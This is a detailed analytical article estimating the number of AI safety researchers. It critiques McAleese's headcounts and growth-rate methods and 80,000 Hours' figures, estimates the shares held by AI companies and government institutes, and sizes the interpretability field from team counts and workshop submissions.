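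The profile compares the 1,100 with 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate of about 300 people and says the number "has clearly grown a lot". Hilton replaced that earlier estimate with 400 in December 2022. The field grew almost fourfold by 2025 if measured from 300, but less than threefold if measured from 400, which is also McAleese's own figure for 2022.

In February 2026, Qureshi (2026) repeated both the 1,100 and the "few thousand" in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. The few thousand in this article are people focusing on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks). These risks include small groups using AI to seize power and people using it to make biological weapons, so the definition is much wider than alignment. Neither article explains how 80,000 Hours arrived at a few thousand. The figure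 is best read as an informed guess about how many people McAleese's list leaves out.

80,000 Hours has a smaller figure for alignment in particular. Benjamin Todd's chapter *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000". (Control is research on keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are wrong.) Todd doesn't give a method for this figure either. It is about two thirds higher than McAleese's 604 technical FTEs and falls within the range of 900 to 1,200 that one of McAleese's readers suggested as a correction. Todd may also just have rounded McAleese's 1,100, including the non-technical half by mistake.

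Todd adds that many other AI risks each have a number of people "in the tens" working on them. If that is right, most of the others in a total of a few thousand must work in a few larger areas, such as general AI policy or security.

A fourth page, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, says that over a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI by 2025. A note cites McAleese's two posts and a 2017 estimate by Todd as sources. The page therefore adds no new evidence, and similar figures elsewhere on the charity's website should not count as independent confirmation.

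80,000 Hours uses these numbers mainly to argue that the field is neglected. Both the profile and Qureshi compare it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with about 3,000 to 4,000 employees. But this compares all the staff of one organisation with a count that leaves out many support staff. According to a note in the profile, the Nature Conservancy says it employs over 1,000 scientists. They are a closer match for the 600 technical AI safety researchers McAleese found worldwide, and still outnumber them.

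## How the growth rate is worked out

McAleese has published two growth rates for the number of technical AI safety researchers, 28% a year in the 2022 post and 21% a year in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Neither rate comes from repeated headcounts. For each post, McAleese took every organisation's founding year and its staff at the time, used a simple rule to guess its size in earlier years, and added up the guesses for each year. McAleese then fitted an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, to the totals. Growth may not have slowed between the two posts, because the rule changed and that change is enough to explain the lower rate.

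### Two rules for guessing past staff

Under the 2022 rule, an organisation's staff rises in a straight line from its founding to the present. Under the 2025 rule, it has its present staff in every year since its founding. If an organisation dates from year f and has N FTEs in the present year T, then its staff in an earlier year t is:

2022 rule: 1 + (N − 1) × (t − f) / (T − f)

2025 rule: N

McAleese's example is an organisation founded in 2015 that has 10 FTEs in 2025.

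| Year | 2022 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 10 |
| 2016 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 2025 | 10 | 10 |

(McAleese described the line as gaining one FTE a year from 1 in 2015, which would reach 11 in 2025, so the steps here are 0.9. The 2022 post starts the line at zero, which makes little difference.)

The two rules agree about the present, but the second gives much higher totals for the early years. A curve that starts higher and ends in the same place has a lower growth rate. Applying both rules to the corrected 2025 table shows the size of the effect:

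| Technical FTEs | 2022 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 9 | 50 |
| 2015 | 25 | 56 |
| 2016 | 34 | 108 |
| 2020 | 80 | 154 |
| 2022 | 158 | 386 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| **Fitted growth per year, 2010–2025** | **29%** | **21%** |

The fitted rates come from fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the yearly totals, which exclude the three closed organisations from 2024 on. The 2025 rule reproduces McAleese's published 21%. Applied to the same organisations and staff numbers, the 2022 rule gives almost the same rate as McAleese found in 2022. The fall from 28% to 21% is therefore not evidence that the field's growth has slowed.

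A reader who remembered the field in 2015 said that about 50 FTEs was too many for that year and would have guessed at most 30 people. McAleese agreed and attributed the overestimate to the rule. Google DeepMind was founded in 2010 and has 30 FTEs in the table, so the rule counts 30 safety researchers there from its first year, which is more than half of the 2015 total. The straight line gives 25 for 2015, which is consistent with the reader's guess.

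McAleese thought a straight line might be more realistic, but pointed out that it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. The line also seems too low for recent years, since it gives 158 FTEs for 2022, when McAleese's count at the time found 197 at fewer organisations.

The change of rule also explains nearly all of the upward revision for 2016. Another reader had inferred from that revision that the present count is 50% to 100% too low. Under the straight-line rule, the longer 2025 list gives only 34 FTEs for 2016, compared with 31 from the list behind the 2022 growth model. The present count may still be far too low, but the 2016 figures don't show that.

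Founding years are another source of error, especially under the 2025 rule, where a wrong year shifts an organisation's entire staff. In 2022, McAleese called the years for three university groups rough guesses, but thought the model was fairly robust to them. Between the two posts, DeepMind's year changed from 2012 to 2010 and Sam Bowman's group's from 2020 to 2022. For a large company, the founding year is also a poor guide to when anyone there began working on safety. Leaving out organisations that have closed has the opposite effect to the 2025 rule, making the past look smaller and growth look faster.

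One reader thought McAleese's graphs showed growth levelling off in 2025, like the top of an S-curve. McAleese replied that it was only September and that the data did not yet include all of the year's new organisations. The counting rule makes this problem worse because it adds each organisation's full present staff in the year it was founded. All growth in a given year therefore comes from organisations founded that year, and hiring by older ones never appears as growth. The table has 15 organisations founded in 2024, with 83 FTEs, and only five founded in 2025, with 24. This method would show growth levelling off in 2025 even if every older organisation were hiring quickly.

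The non-technical growth rate is even less reliable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* says that "linear models" describe growth of about 30% a year, but a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth rate isn't constant. The 30% matches the average annual growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025. The 2010 figure is DeepMind's 2025 governance staff, counted as if they had all been there since the company was founded. Starting from 2014, when the same method gives 49 FTEs, lowers the rate to 23%.

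McAleese has one repeated measurement for this part of the field. The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025, or almost 90% a year. Researchers choose these labels themselves, so the increase partly reflects how popular the term has become.

### Growth between the two counts

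A simpler method is to compare the 2022 and 2025 totals directly. If a total goes from N₁ to N₂ in t years, then:

growth per year: g = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t) − 1

doubling time in years: ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

McAleese's rounded totals went from 300 to 600 in three years. The cube root of 2 is about 1.26, so growth was 26% a year and the doubling time was three years. Other versions of the comparison give very different answers:

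| Technical FTEs compared | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded totals | 300 | 600 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Sums of the rows | 277 | 604 | 30% | 2.7 years |
| Leaving out the 80 unaffiliated people of 2022 | 197 | 604 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Assuming 80 unaffiliated people in 2025 as well | 277 | 684 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| Adding the 143 FTEs at older organisations missed in 2022 | 420 | 604 | 13% | 5.7 years |
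| Making both of these additions | 420 | 684 | 18% | 4.3 years |
| Only the 17 bodies on both lists | 167 | 223 | 10% | 7.2 years |

The first version of the 2025 post gave a total of 620, which would raise the 30% to 31% and the 45% to between 46% and 47%.

Unlike the unadjusted totals, the 45% growth figure compares organisations with organisations, but some of the increase comes from better coverage. The rows that add all 143 FTEs to the 2022 total overcorrect for that better coverage. Only the last row repeats a headcount of the same organisations, and it is a poor measure of the whole field because most of the growth was at new ones.

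A growth rate of roughly 18% to 35% a year seems reasonable, which would double the number of researchers every two to just over four years. Both of McAleese's published rates fall within this range, although the method behind them could easily have produced rates outside it.

Ryan Kidd of MATS gives a similar figure in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), writing that "deployed research talent" was growing by only 25% a year, which means doubling about every three years. Kidd doesn't show the calculation, and had shared data on organisations with McAleese, so the figure may not be independent. Kidd also discusses making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, the field would become about six times larger. Kidd blames the slow growth partly on funders, who have sometimes deliberately held back new organisations for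 fear of growing too fast.

### How the 2022 forecast turned out

The exponential curve in the 2022 post also served as a forecast. According to McAleese, it predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The count found 604, so the forecast was 20% too low. Yet 300 researchers growing at 28% a year for three years would have reached 629, which is slightly too high. (By coincidence, 629 is also the total of the 2025 table with the closed organisations included.)

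The difference comes from the starting point. Dividing 484 by 1.28³ puts the curve at about 231 in 2022. McAleese had fitted it to an earlier set of guesses that added up to 237. That set counted only 50 people from the Alignment Forum, compared with 80 unaffiliated people in the final table, and left out four groups with 20 researchers between them. McAleese also later reduced its numbers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Starting from the final sum of 277, the same growth rate gives 581 for 2025, only 4% below the count.

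The forecast's apparent success is weak evidence for the growth rate, because the 2025 count covers more organisations than the forecast did. Without the 143 FTEs at older organisations that the first list missed, the 2025 total would be 461, a little below the 484. Adding back 80 unaffiliated people would make it 541. The forecast is therefore too low, too high or about right, depending on how one matches the two lists.

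The forecast for organisations shows the effect of coverage more clearly. In 2022, McAleese found that the number of technical organisations was growing by about 14% a year and predicted that it would double from 20 to 40 by 2029. The corrected 2025 table has 66 active organisations. But 39 of the organisations in that table date from 2022 or earlier, so the field had nearly reached the predicted 40 before the forecast began.

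McAleese's longer-term forecast in the 2022 post was 1,000 technical researchers, by 2028 in one part and by 2030 in another. If the count grew by 18% to 35% a year from 604 in September 2025, it would reach about 740 to 880 in December 2026 and 1,000 between mid-2027 and late 2028. These projections are extrapolated from an uncertain count and apply only to the kinds of organisation that McAleese lists.

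McAleese extrapolated the same way in the 2024 reply to Vaipan, applying 28% annual growth to the 400 technical and non-technical researchers of 2022 to get about 580 a year and a half later. The 28% rate was based on the number of technical researchers alone.

### Compared with work on AI capabilities

Some readers wanted to know whether safety research was keeping up with work on AI capabilities, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. One commenter on the 2025 post put growth in the capabilities field at 30% to 40% a year, compared with McAleese's 21% for safety research. The commenter had quoted a passage saying that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. The commenter's figure is closer to the growth in papers. Doubling every two years is 41% a year, while OpenAI's staff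 grew by nearly 80% a year if the increase took four years.

There is no published count of capabilities researchers over time. Even their present number depends heavily on how they are defined. In the 2022 Twitter thread, Todd said there were more than 100,000, while McAleese's estimate was far lower because it included only people who advance the state of the art.

The available substitute is the total staff of the leading AI companies. Unlike the safety growth rates, these growth rates come from counts made at different dates. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, collected the counts mainly from market research firms and estimated that staff numbers were multiplying by 2.0 a year at OpenAI (then about 7,400 employees), 2.4 at Anthropic (about 2,300) and 1.4 at DeepMind (about 6,700). Many of the counts are dated only to a month or a year, and choosing different dates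 within that period could change a multiple by up to 0.4.

The growth rate also depends on the source of the staff numbers. Using Epoch AI's database, which draws on company statements and press reports, Heninger found growth of 1.7 times a year at OpenAI and 3 times at Anthropic. Since the end of 2023, the market research figures for OpenAI have been about twice as high as those in the press reports. Heninger couldn't explain the gap, but mentioned that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had cautioned against the higher numbers.

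Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that its staff grew from 85 to 300 during 2023, but Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) gives 617 employees for 2023 and 4,747 for June 2026. Revelio's figures imply that the company roughly doubled each year. Starting from Pasricha's 300 and ending at Revelio's 4,747 would imply that it about tripled each year, so mixing sources can produce a growth rate that neither source shows.

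All of these numbers include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used yearly headcounts for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek to study how far researchers can make up for limited computing power. Their data didn't separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, so they assumed the ratio between the two groups stayed constant.

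That assumption is doubtful for recent years. Epoch AI analysed the companies' job postings and found an increase concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. If such jobs make up a growing share of staff, growth in total headcount overstates growth in research staff. For example, OpenAI's staff would grow almost fivefold in three years at 1.7 times a year. If the share doing research halved over the same period, research staff would grow by only 35% a year. The same halving would reduce DeepMind's growth from 40% a year to 11%.

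Comparisons between the companies are also rough. OpenAI's total includes its support staff, but Epoch AI counts only Google's main AI division, whose support staff may work elsewhere in Google. That division also grew when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, which added no researchers to the field. The three companies are among the most successful, so they have probably grown faster than capabilities research as a whole.

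Total staff at OpenAI and Anthropic has clearly grown faster than the safety field, whichever of these sources is used. Capabilities research probably has too, but that is less certain. McAleese's two counts put Anthropic's safety staff at 15 in 2022 and 40 in 2025, which is growth of 39% a year. The lower of Heninger's two estimates has the company as a whole growing by 140% a year. McAleese had low confidence in the figure of 15, but even if the true number was five, the bottom of McAleese's range, safety staff would have doubled each year, which is still slower than the company as a whole.

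## Safety teams inside AI companies and government institutes

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ about 15% of the full-time-equivalent technical staff in McAleese's 2025 table. Adding the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, brings the share to 23%. McAleese guessed the company figures from outside, and a statement by a DeepMind safety lead suggests DeepMind's is too low. Higher figures would raise the four companies' share to nearly 30%.

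### Shares by employer

These sums use McAleese's totals of 277 technical FTEs for 2022 and 604 for 2025.

| Employers | Sum | FTEs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 | 20 + 20 + 15 | 55 | 20% |
| The same three companies, 2025 | 30 + 15 + 40 | 85 | 14% |
| With Meta, 2025 | 85 + 5 | 90 | 15% |
| With the UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | 90 + 50 | 140 | 23% |
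| Five largest employers, 2025 | 50 + 40 + 31 + 30 + 30 | 181 | 30% |
| Ten largest employers, 2025 | 181 + 29 + 20 + 20 + 19 + 18 | 287 | 48% |

The five largest organisations are the UK institute, Anthropic, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI models can do), DeepMind and Apart Research. The share of the ten largest is less certain, because they include MATS and Constellation, which mainly support researchers who may work for someone else.

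The three companies' share seems to have fallen from 20% to 14% in three years. But the 2025 list is longer and has no row for unaffiliated people, so the result depends on how one matches the two lists:

| Basis of comparison | Three companies, 2022 | Three companies, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 55 of 277 (20%) | 85 of 604 (14%) |
| Without the 80 unaffiliated people of 2022 | 55 of 197 (28%) | 85 of 604 (14%) |
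| Only the 17 bodies on both lists | 55 of 167 (33%) | 85 of 223 (38%) |
| Adding 143 FTEs at older organisations to 2022 and 80 unaffiliated people to 2025 | 55 of 420 (13%) | 85 of 684 (12%) |

Among organisations on both lists, the companies' share rose, mostly because of Anthropic. The share hardly changes in the last row, which adjusts for both differences between the lists but probably overcorrects for the first. The tables are therefore poor evidence that research has moved away from the companies.

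Economists have a formula for concentration in markets that also works for employers. If employer i has nᵢ FTEs, then:

effective number of employers = (Σnᵢ)² / Σnᵢ²

The effective number of employers equals the actual number when all are the same size, and falls towards one as a single employer comes to dominate. It is about 31 for 2025 (604² / 11,816), although the table has 66 active rows, and about 15 for the organisations listed for 2022. Much of the increase again comes from the 2025 list being longer. For the 17 bodies on both lists, the effective number fell slightly, from about 12 to 11.

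The companies' share also depends on which firms count as AI companies. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, has 29 FTEs in the technical table, and four AI security start-ups (Lakera, Realm Labs, Virtue AI and Gray Swan AI) have 15 between them. Including these five firms would raise the share to 22%. Also adding all of the estimated 50 employees of Safe Superintelligence, which the table omits, would raise it to 28%. The table also has no row for Microsoft, Elon Musk's xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* listed xAI among the companies with safety or governance teams, but called its effort "more minimal".

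### Testing the company figures

In 2024, a lead on DeepMind's safety work said the company's AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety teams had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who was counted. The range excluded people working on the safety of current products and on adversarial robustness (making models hard to trick). The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024.

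Those growth rates make it possible to check McAleese's earlier count. Dividing by both gives the size of the teams at the end of 2022:

30 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 16

50 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 26

McAleese's 2022 figure of 20 is near the middle of this range and much better than the figure in an early draft of the post, which gave DeepMind only five researchers. The check is approximate because the lead calculated growth using one arbitrary boundary and only expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

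The 2025 figure looks less accurate. McAleese put DeepMind at 30 people in September 2025, the lowest number the lead had thought defensible a year earlier. If the teams had grown by 38% again, they would have had between 41 and 69 people. They may have grown more slowly, but in February 2025 they were recruiting and said a shortage of people was by far their biggest constraint. The total could still have been 30 under a narrow definition of who counts, if new recruits only replaced people who left.

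In early 2025, the same lead wrote that Anthropic "likely has a substantially larger safety team" than DeepMind. The lead added that OpenAI's team had varied drastically in size, but was probably about as large as DeepMind's before people started to leave. McAleese's figures put the companies in the same order, with 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. But if DeepMind had 50 people, a "substantially larger" team at Anthropic would have many more than 40.

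This estimate comes from a rival of Anthropic, and the lead used it to defend DeepMind against the charge that its bureaucracy stifled research. The lead pointed out that Anthropic and DeepMind had published similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024. A higher estimate of Anthropic's team size therefore made DeepMind's team look more productive. The lead called the comparison a "very dumb baseline" and noted that it ignored unpublished work.

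If the comparison is right, it also shows that two teams with similar numbers of papers can differ greatly in size. This is a weakness in estimating staff from publications, as McAleese partly did for the companies.

Comments on McAleese's 2022 post offer a better check on its figure of 20 for OpenAI. One reader doubted that even ten people there worked fully on long-term risks. In 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A later commenter put that team at about 20, attributing the number to Jan Leike, one of its leaders, and guessed that the previous alignment team had been much smaller, "probably only 5-10 people". If that guess is right, McAleese's figure is two to four times the size of the dedicated team in 2022. McAleese counted people who had written safety papers at OpenAI, which could easily produce such a gap.

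Even the higher estimates are small compared with the companies' total staff. If the market research staff totals that Heninger collected are accurate, McAleese's figures amount to 1.7% of staff at Anthropic, 0.4% at DeepMind and 0.2% at OpenAI. Using the same totals, 100 safety researchers at Anthropic and 69 at DeepMind would be about 4% and 1% of staff.

### Government institutes

McAleese's 2022 technical count includes almost no government researchers, because the UK institute was founded in 2023. By 2025 the institute had 50 technical FTEs, more than any other employer on the list and 21% of the FTEs at organizations founded since the start of 2023. The UK government's decision to create it therefore explains a noticeable part of the field's measured growth. The only other government body in the technical table is ARIA, a British research funding agency, with one FTE.

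The non-technical table adds 25 governance staff at the UK institute, 50 at the European AI Office, 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), and 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind. Across both tables, government bodies have 136 of the 1,093 FTEs (12%) and the four companies have 110 (10%).

Leaving out the European AI Office, much of whose work has little to do with severe risks, would lower governments' share to 8% and erase that small lead. However, the division between the two tables understates governments' share of technical research. All 60 FTEs at the European and American offices count as non-technical, but testing models for dangerous capabilities is technical work under the usual definition. If half of those FTEs did such work, governments would have 81 of 634 technical FTEs, or 13%, close to the four companies' share.

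The figures for government bodies are also suspiciously round. McAleese puts the UK institute's relevant staff at 50 technical and 25 non-technical, and this exact two-to-one split is more likely a guess than a count of job titles.

### The companies' share under low and high figures

The 2025 table gives no ranges, but the evidence above is enough for a low and a high case. Anthropic's low figure is McAleese's 40, since a smaller team would hardly be "substantially larger" than a DeepMind team of 30. Its high figure assumes that "substantially larger" could mean twice DeepMind's upper figure of 50. DeepMind's low figure is the lowest its lead gave, and its high figure is the highest the lead gave plus a year's growth. OpenAI's low figure is the smallest guess for its earlier alignment team, and its high figure is the upper estimate for DeepMind's teams at the end of 2023, before the departures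 from OpenAI. The high case doubles the UK institute's figure because it is a round number and could be far off.

| Technical FTEs, 2025 | McAleese | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 30 | 69 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 5 | 36 |
| Meta | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| All other rows | 464 | 464 | 464 |
| **Total** | **604** | **594** | **774** |
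| **Four companies** | **90 (15%)** | **80 (13%)** | **210 (27%)** |

Combining the low company figures with the high one for the institute, or the reverse, only widens the range to between 12% and 29%. The four companies do not employ a majority in any of these cases. To do so, they would need more than 514 technical safety staff, nearly six times McAleese's figure for them. In the high case, though, the four companies and the UK institute together employ 40% of the field.

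The high case probably overstates concentration, because it raises the figures for four employers and leaves the rest unchanged. McAleese's table is most likely to undercount university groups. For example, it lists 10 FTEs at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a member of the center estimates 18.

The companies' share of staff is also an incomplete measure of their importance. Some research is hard to do outside a frontier lab because it requires a frontier model's internal parameters or large amounts of computing power. Company researchers also direct the work of people they don't employ. Over a year, about ten members of DeepMind's safety team who did substantial outside mentoring supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. That is more people than McAleese counts on the team itself, though many probably took part for only some of the year. These external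 researchers would be counted under a training programme or university, if at all.

The companies might have a larger share when measured by spending. The DeepMind lead was "pretty unsure" whether Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the field, had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on that one team. This is a guess, since the lead had only skimmed the foundation's grants, but machine-learning researchers at a large company do cost far more than most people at a non-profit or university.

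### When a team moves or closes

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in 2024. A count based on named teams would show a loss of about 20 researchers, but the effect on the field depends on where they went. Those who continued the same research on another OpenAI team would still count under OpenAI. Those who took safety jobs at Anthropic, as Leike did, would change the two companies' shares but not the field's total. Only those who stopped working on safety would reduce the total. McAleese's figures for OpenAI, which fell from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025, don't show the growth to 2023 or the departures that followed.

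When an organisation closes, its researchers can also drop off the list without leaving the field. McAleese, for example, reclassified the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an advocacy organisation, changing its entry from 10 technical FTEs to five non-technical ones. Any of its researchers who continued independently would probably be missing from the technical count.

In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The team's new department, Global Affairs, handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* gives the same number, as does Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology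 site iXBT that credits the business news site Quartz. The three accounts may all derive from the same original report, so their agreement only weakly confirms the number.

The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also studies how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. Helen King, the DeepMind vice-president who leads the team, said its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to DeepMind, according to Darth Sahara. Google said combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over its products. Several members of the team worried about their independence and their access to the people who build the models. DIGITIMES also reported concern inside the company that the team would be less able to identify risks in new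 models.

If King is right, the transfer did not change the amount of safety research at Google, but it could still change a headcount of safety researchers by as many as 90. The table below shows how the transfer would change McAleese's 2025 totals, assuming that his figure of 30 for DeepMind includes none of the team and that all 90 do relevant work. The second assumption is too generous, since some of the team study users' behaviour.

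| How an estimator treats the team | DeepMind or Google row, before and after | Technical total, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out as product safety | 30, then 30 | 604, then 604 |
| Includes it, with one row for all of Google | 120, then 120 | 694, then 694 |
| Includes it, but only while it belongs to DeepMind | 120, then 30 | 694, then 604 |

Under the last rule, the field would appear to shrink by 13% in a month when nobody stopped working on safety. An estimator who classified people by department might also move all 90 to the non-technical total, raising it from 489 to 579. Listing staff by company and type of work avoids both errors, but outsiders often can't tell what each person works on.

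Google had moved people in the opposite direction in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams in its research division would join DeepMind to be closer to where the company built its models. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety department, where Google was investing more in testing. DeepMind's count of safety staff could therefore have jumped in 2024 and fallen in 2026 without any change in Google's total.

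Company announcements about future hiring are even less useful for counting. In May 2021, Google said it would double its AI ethics research department to 200 people, but Marian Croak, who led the department, gave no date for reaching that number. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that some former members said they had seen little progress. Most counts of AI safety researchers leave out AI ethics work, and including it could add many people. Google's department already had about 100 people, five times McAleese's 2022 figure for DeepMind.

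Ordinary job changes can also shift the companies' shares. Zeki Data, a British data company, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining AI talent while DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were struggling (Fortune, 2026). Its analysis covers engineering talent in general, so it can't show whether safety researchers followed the same pattern. If ten safety researchers had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, McAleese's figure for DeepMind would fall from 30 to 20 and the figure for Anthropic would rise from 40 to 50. Anthropic would then tie with the UK institute as the largest employer in the table, while the four companies' combined share would stay at 15%.

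## How many researchers work on interpretability

Between 80 and 190 people worked full time on interpretability in late 2025, around half of them at Anthropic, Goodfire or Google DeepMind. McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives each organisation a research category and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). The range is a corrected sum of the FTEs at the ten organisations labelled "interpretability".

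| Organisation | Founded | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **122** |

The 122 FTEs working on interpretability are 20% of the technical total of 604. Only the miscellaneous research category is larger, with 190. Six of the ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2024, and they have 57 of the 83 FTEs at technical organisations founded that year.

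### One label for each organisation

Because each organisation has only one label, all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff count as interpretability researchers. Anthropic's website lists several research teams, including Interpretability, Alignment, Societal Impacts and the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find out what they can do. The website doesn't give the teams' sizes, but it shows 35 posts from Interpretability, 50 from Alignment, 38 from the Frontier Red Team and 30 from Societal Impacts.

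Dividing the 40 people in proportion to these posts would put nine in interpretability. If McAleese's 40 covers only the Interpretability and Alignment teams, the same method gives 16. Posts are as rough a guide to staff numbers as papers are. The 40 may also be too low. If there are 100 safety staff, the high figure from the previous section, the larger of the two shares (41%) gives 41 interpretability researchers, almost exactly the number in the table.

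McAleese, by contrast, undercounts interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, putting all 30 of its FTEs under miscellaneous research. Yet DeepMind has a team for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the subject that tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned. *Neel Nanda*, a mentor profile from the training programme MATS, names Nanda as the team's leader but doesn't give the team's size. A range of 5 to 20 people is a guess, and 20 is probably too high, since it would be two thirds of all the technical safety staff McAleese counted at DeepMind.

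Transluce is harder to classify because only some of its research involves looking inside a network. Its website sorts the work into incident investigations, evaluations, and training models for oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes an agreement to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to review the company's alignment evaluations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Transluce and Goodfire as assessors alongside METR and Apollo Research, both of which McAleese labelled "Evals". A low estimate can reasonably leave Transluce out.

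That leaves 452 FTEs at organisations with other labels, such as OpenAI (LLM safety) and the UK AI Security Institute (evals). Some of these people must do interpretability research, but the table doesn't show how many. If one in ten did, they would add about 45 FTEs.

| Interpretability FTEs, 2025 | As labelled | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 9 | 41 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 5 | 20 |
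| Goodfire | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Transluce | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Seven other labelled bodies | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Organisations with other labels | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| **Total** | **122** | **81** | **188** |

The geometric mean of the low and high totals is 123, almost the same as the uncorrected sum of 122, because the corrections for Anthropic and Transluce happen to cancel out those for DeepMind and everyone else. The uncorrected sum is therefore usable as a rough total for the field, but its breakdown by employer is not reliable.

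Neither column is adjusted for university groups that McAleese missed. The interpretability list includes only two university groups, which account for 17 of its 122 FTEs (14%), compared with 22% for university groups in the full technical table. Either interpretability is less academic than other safety research, or McAleese missed more of its university groups, in which case even 188 could be too low.

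Counting only research aimed at severe risks from AI would lower the total. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two main uses for the company's platform, designing models and making scientific discoveries. The second includes a search for signs of Alzheimer's disease in a model trained on biological data, which is interpretability research but isn't aimed at those risks. If half of Goodfire's 29 FTEs did work of this kind, the low estimate for a safety-only count would be about 66.

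What counts as interpretability is also changing. Anthropic warned in a job advertisement for its interpretability team that people mean many different things by the word. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team gave up on completely reverse-engineering models in favour of work it could test on practical safety problems, such as monitoring deployed systems for harmful behaviour. A researcher who builds a monitor that reads a model's internal states could count under interpretability or AI control, and might move between the two categories without changing projects.

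In the introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that mechanistic interpretability had gone from "a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". "Hundreds" fits only the top of the range if it means full-time posts, but fits easily if it includes students and part-timers. Even if the field had ten people in 2020, it would have had to grow by about 65% a year to reach 123 in 2025, roughly two to four times the rate for technical safety research as a whole.

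### Submissions and attendance at workshops

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has met three times, at the machine-learning conferences ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, who were programme chairs of the workshop, gives figures on submissions.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
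|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| Share with a single author | 9% | – | 24% |
| Share from people who were first author on more than one | 6% | – | 19% |

Submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years, but one person can submit several papers. The last row of the table allows a rough estimate of the number of first authors. In 2026, repeat first authors submitted about 152 of the 801 papers (19%). Each submitted at least two, so there were at most 76 of them. One submitted six, and if they all had, there would have been about 25. About 649 other people were first author on a single paper, so there were roughly 670 to 730 different first authors in total. The same calculation for 2024 gives just under 140.

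Counting co-authors would raise the number considerably. About 600 of the 2026 submissions had more than one author. If each of those added just one co-author who appeared on no other paper, the total would be about 1,300 people, more than ten times the middle estimate of full-time researchers.

Part of the growth comes from a change in the workshop's submission rules. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work at any stage and specifically welcomed papers already accepted to the main conference. The 801 submissions may therefore include many papers that the 2024 rules would have excluded. Adding them to a count of conference papers would also count some work twice.

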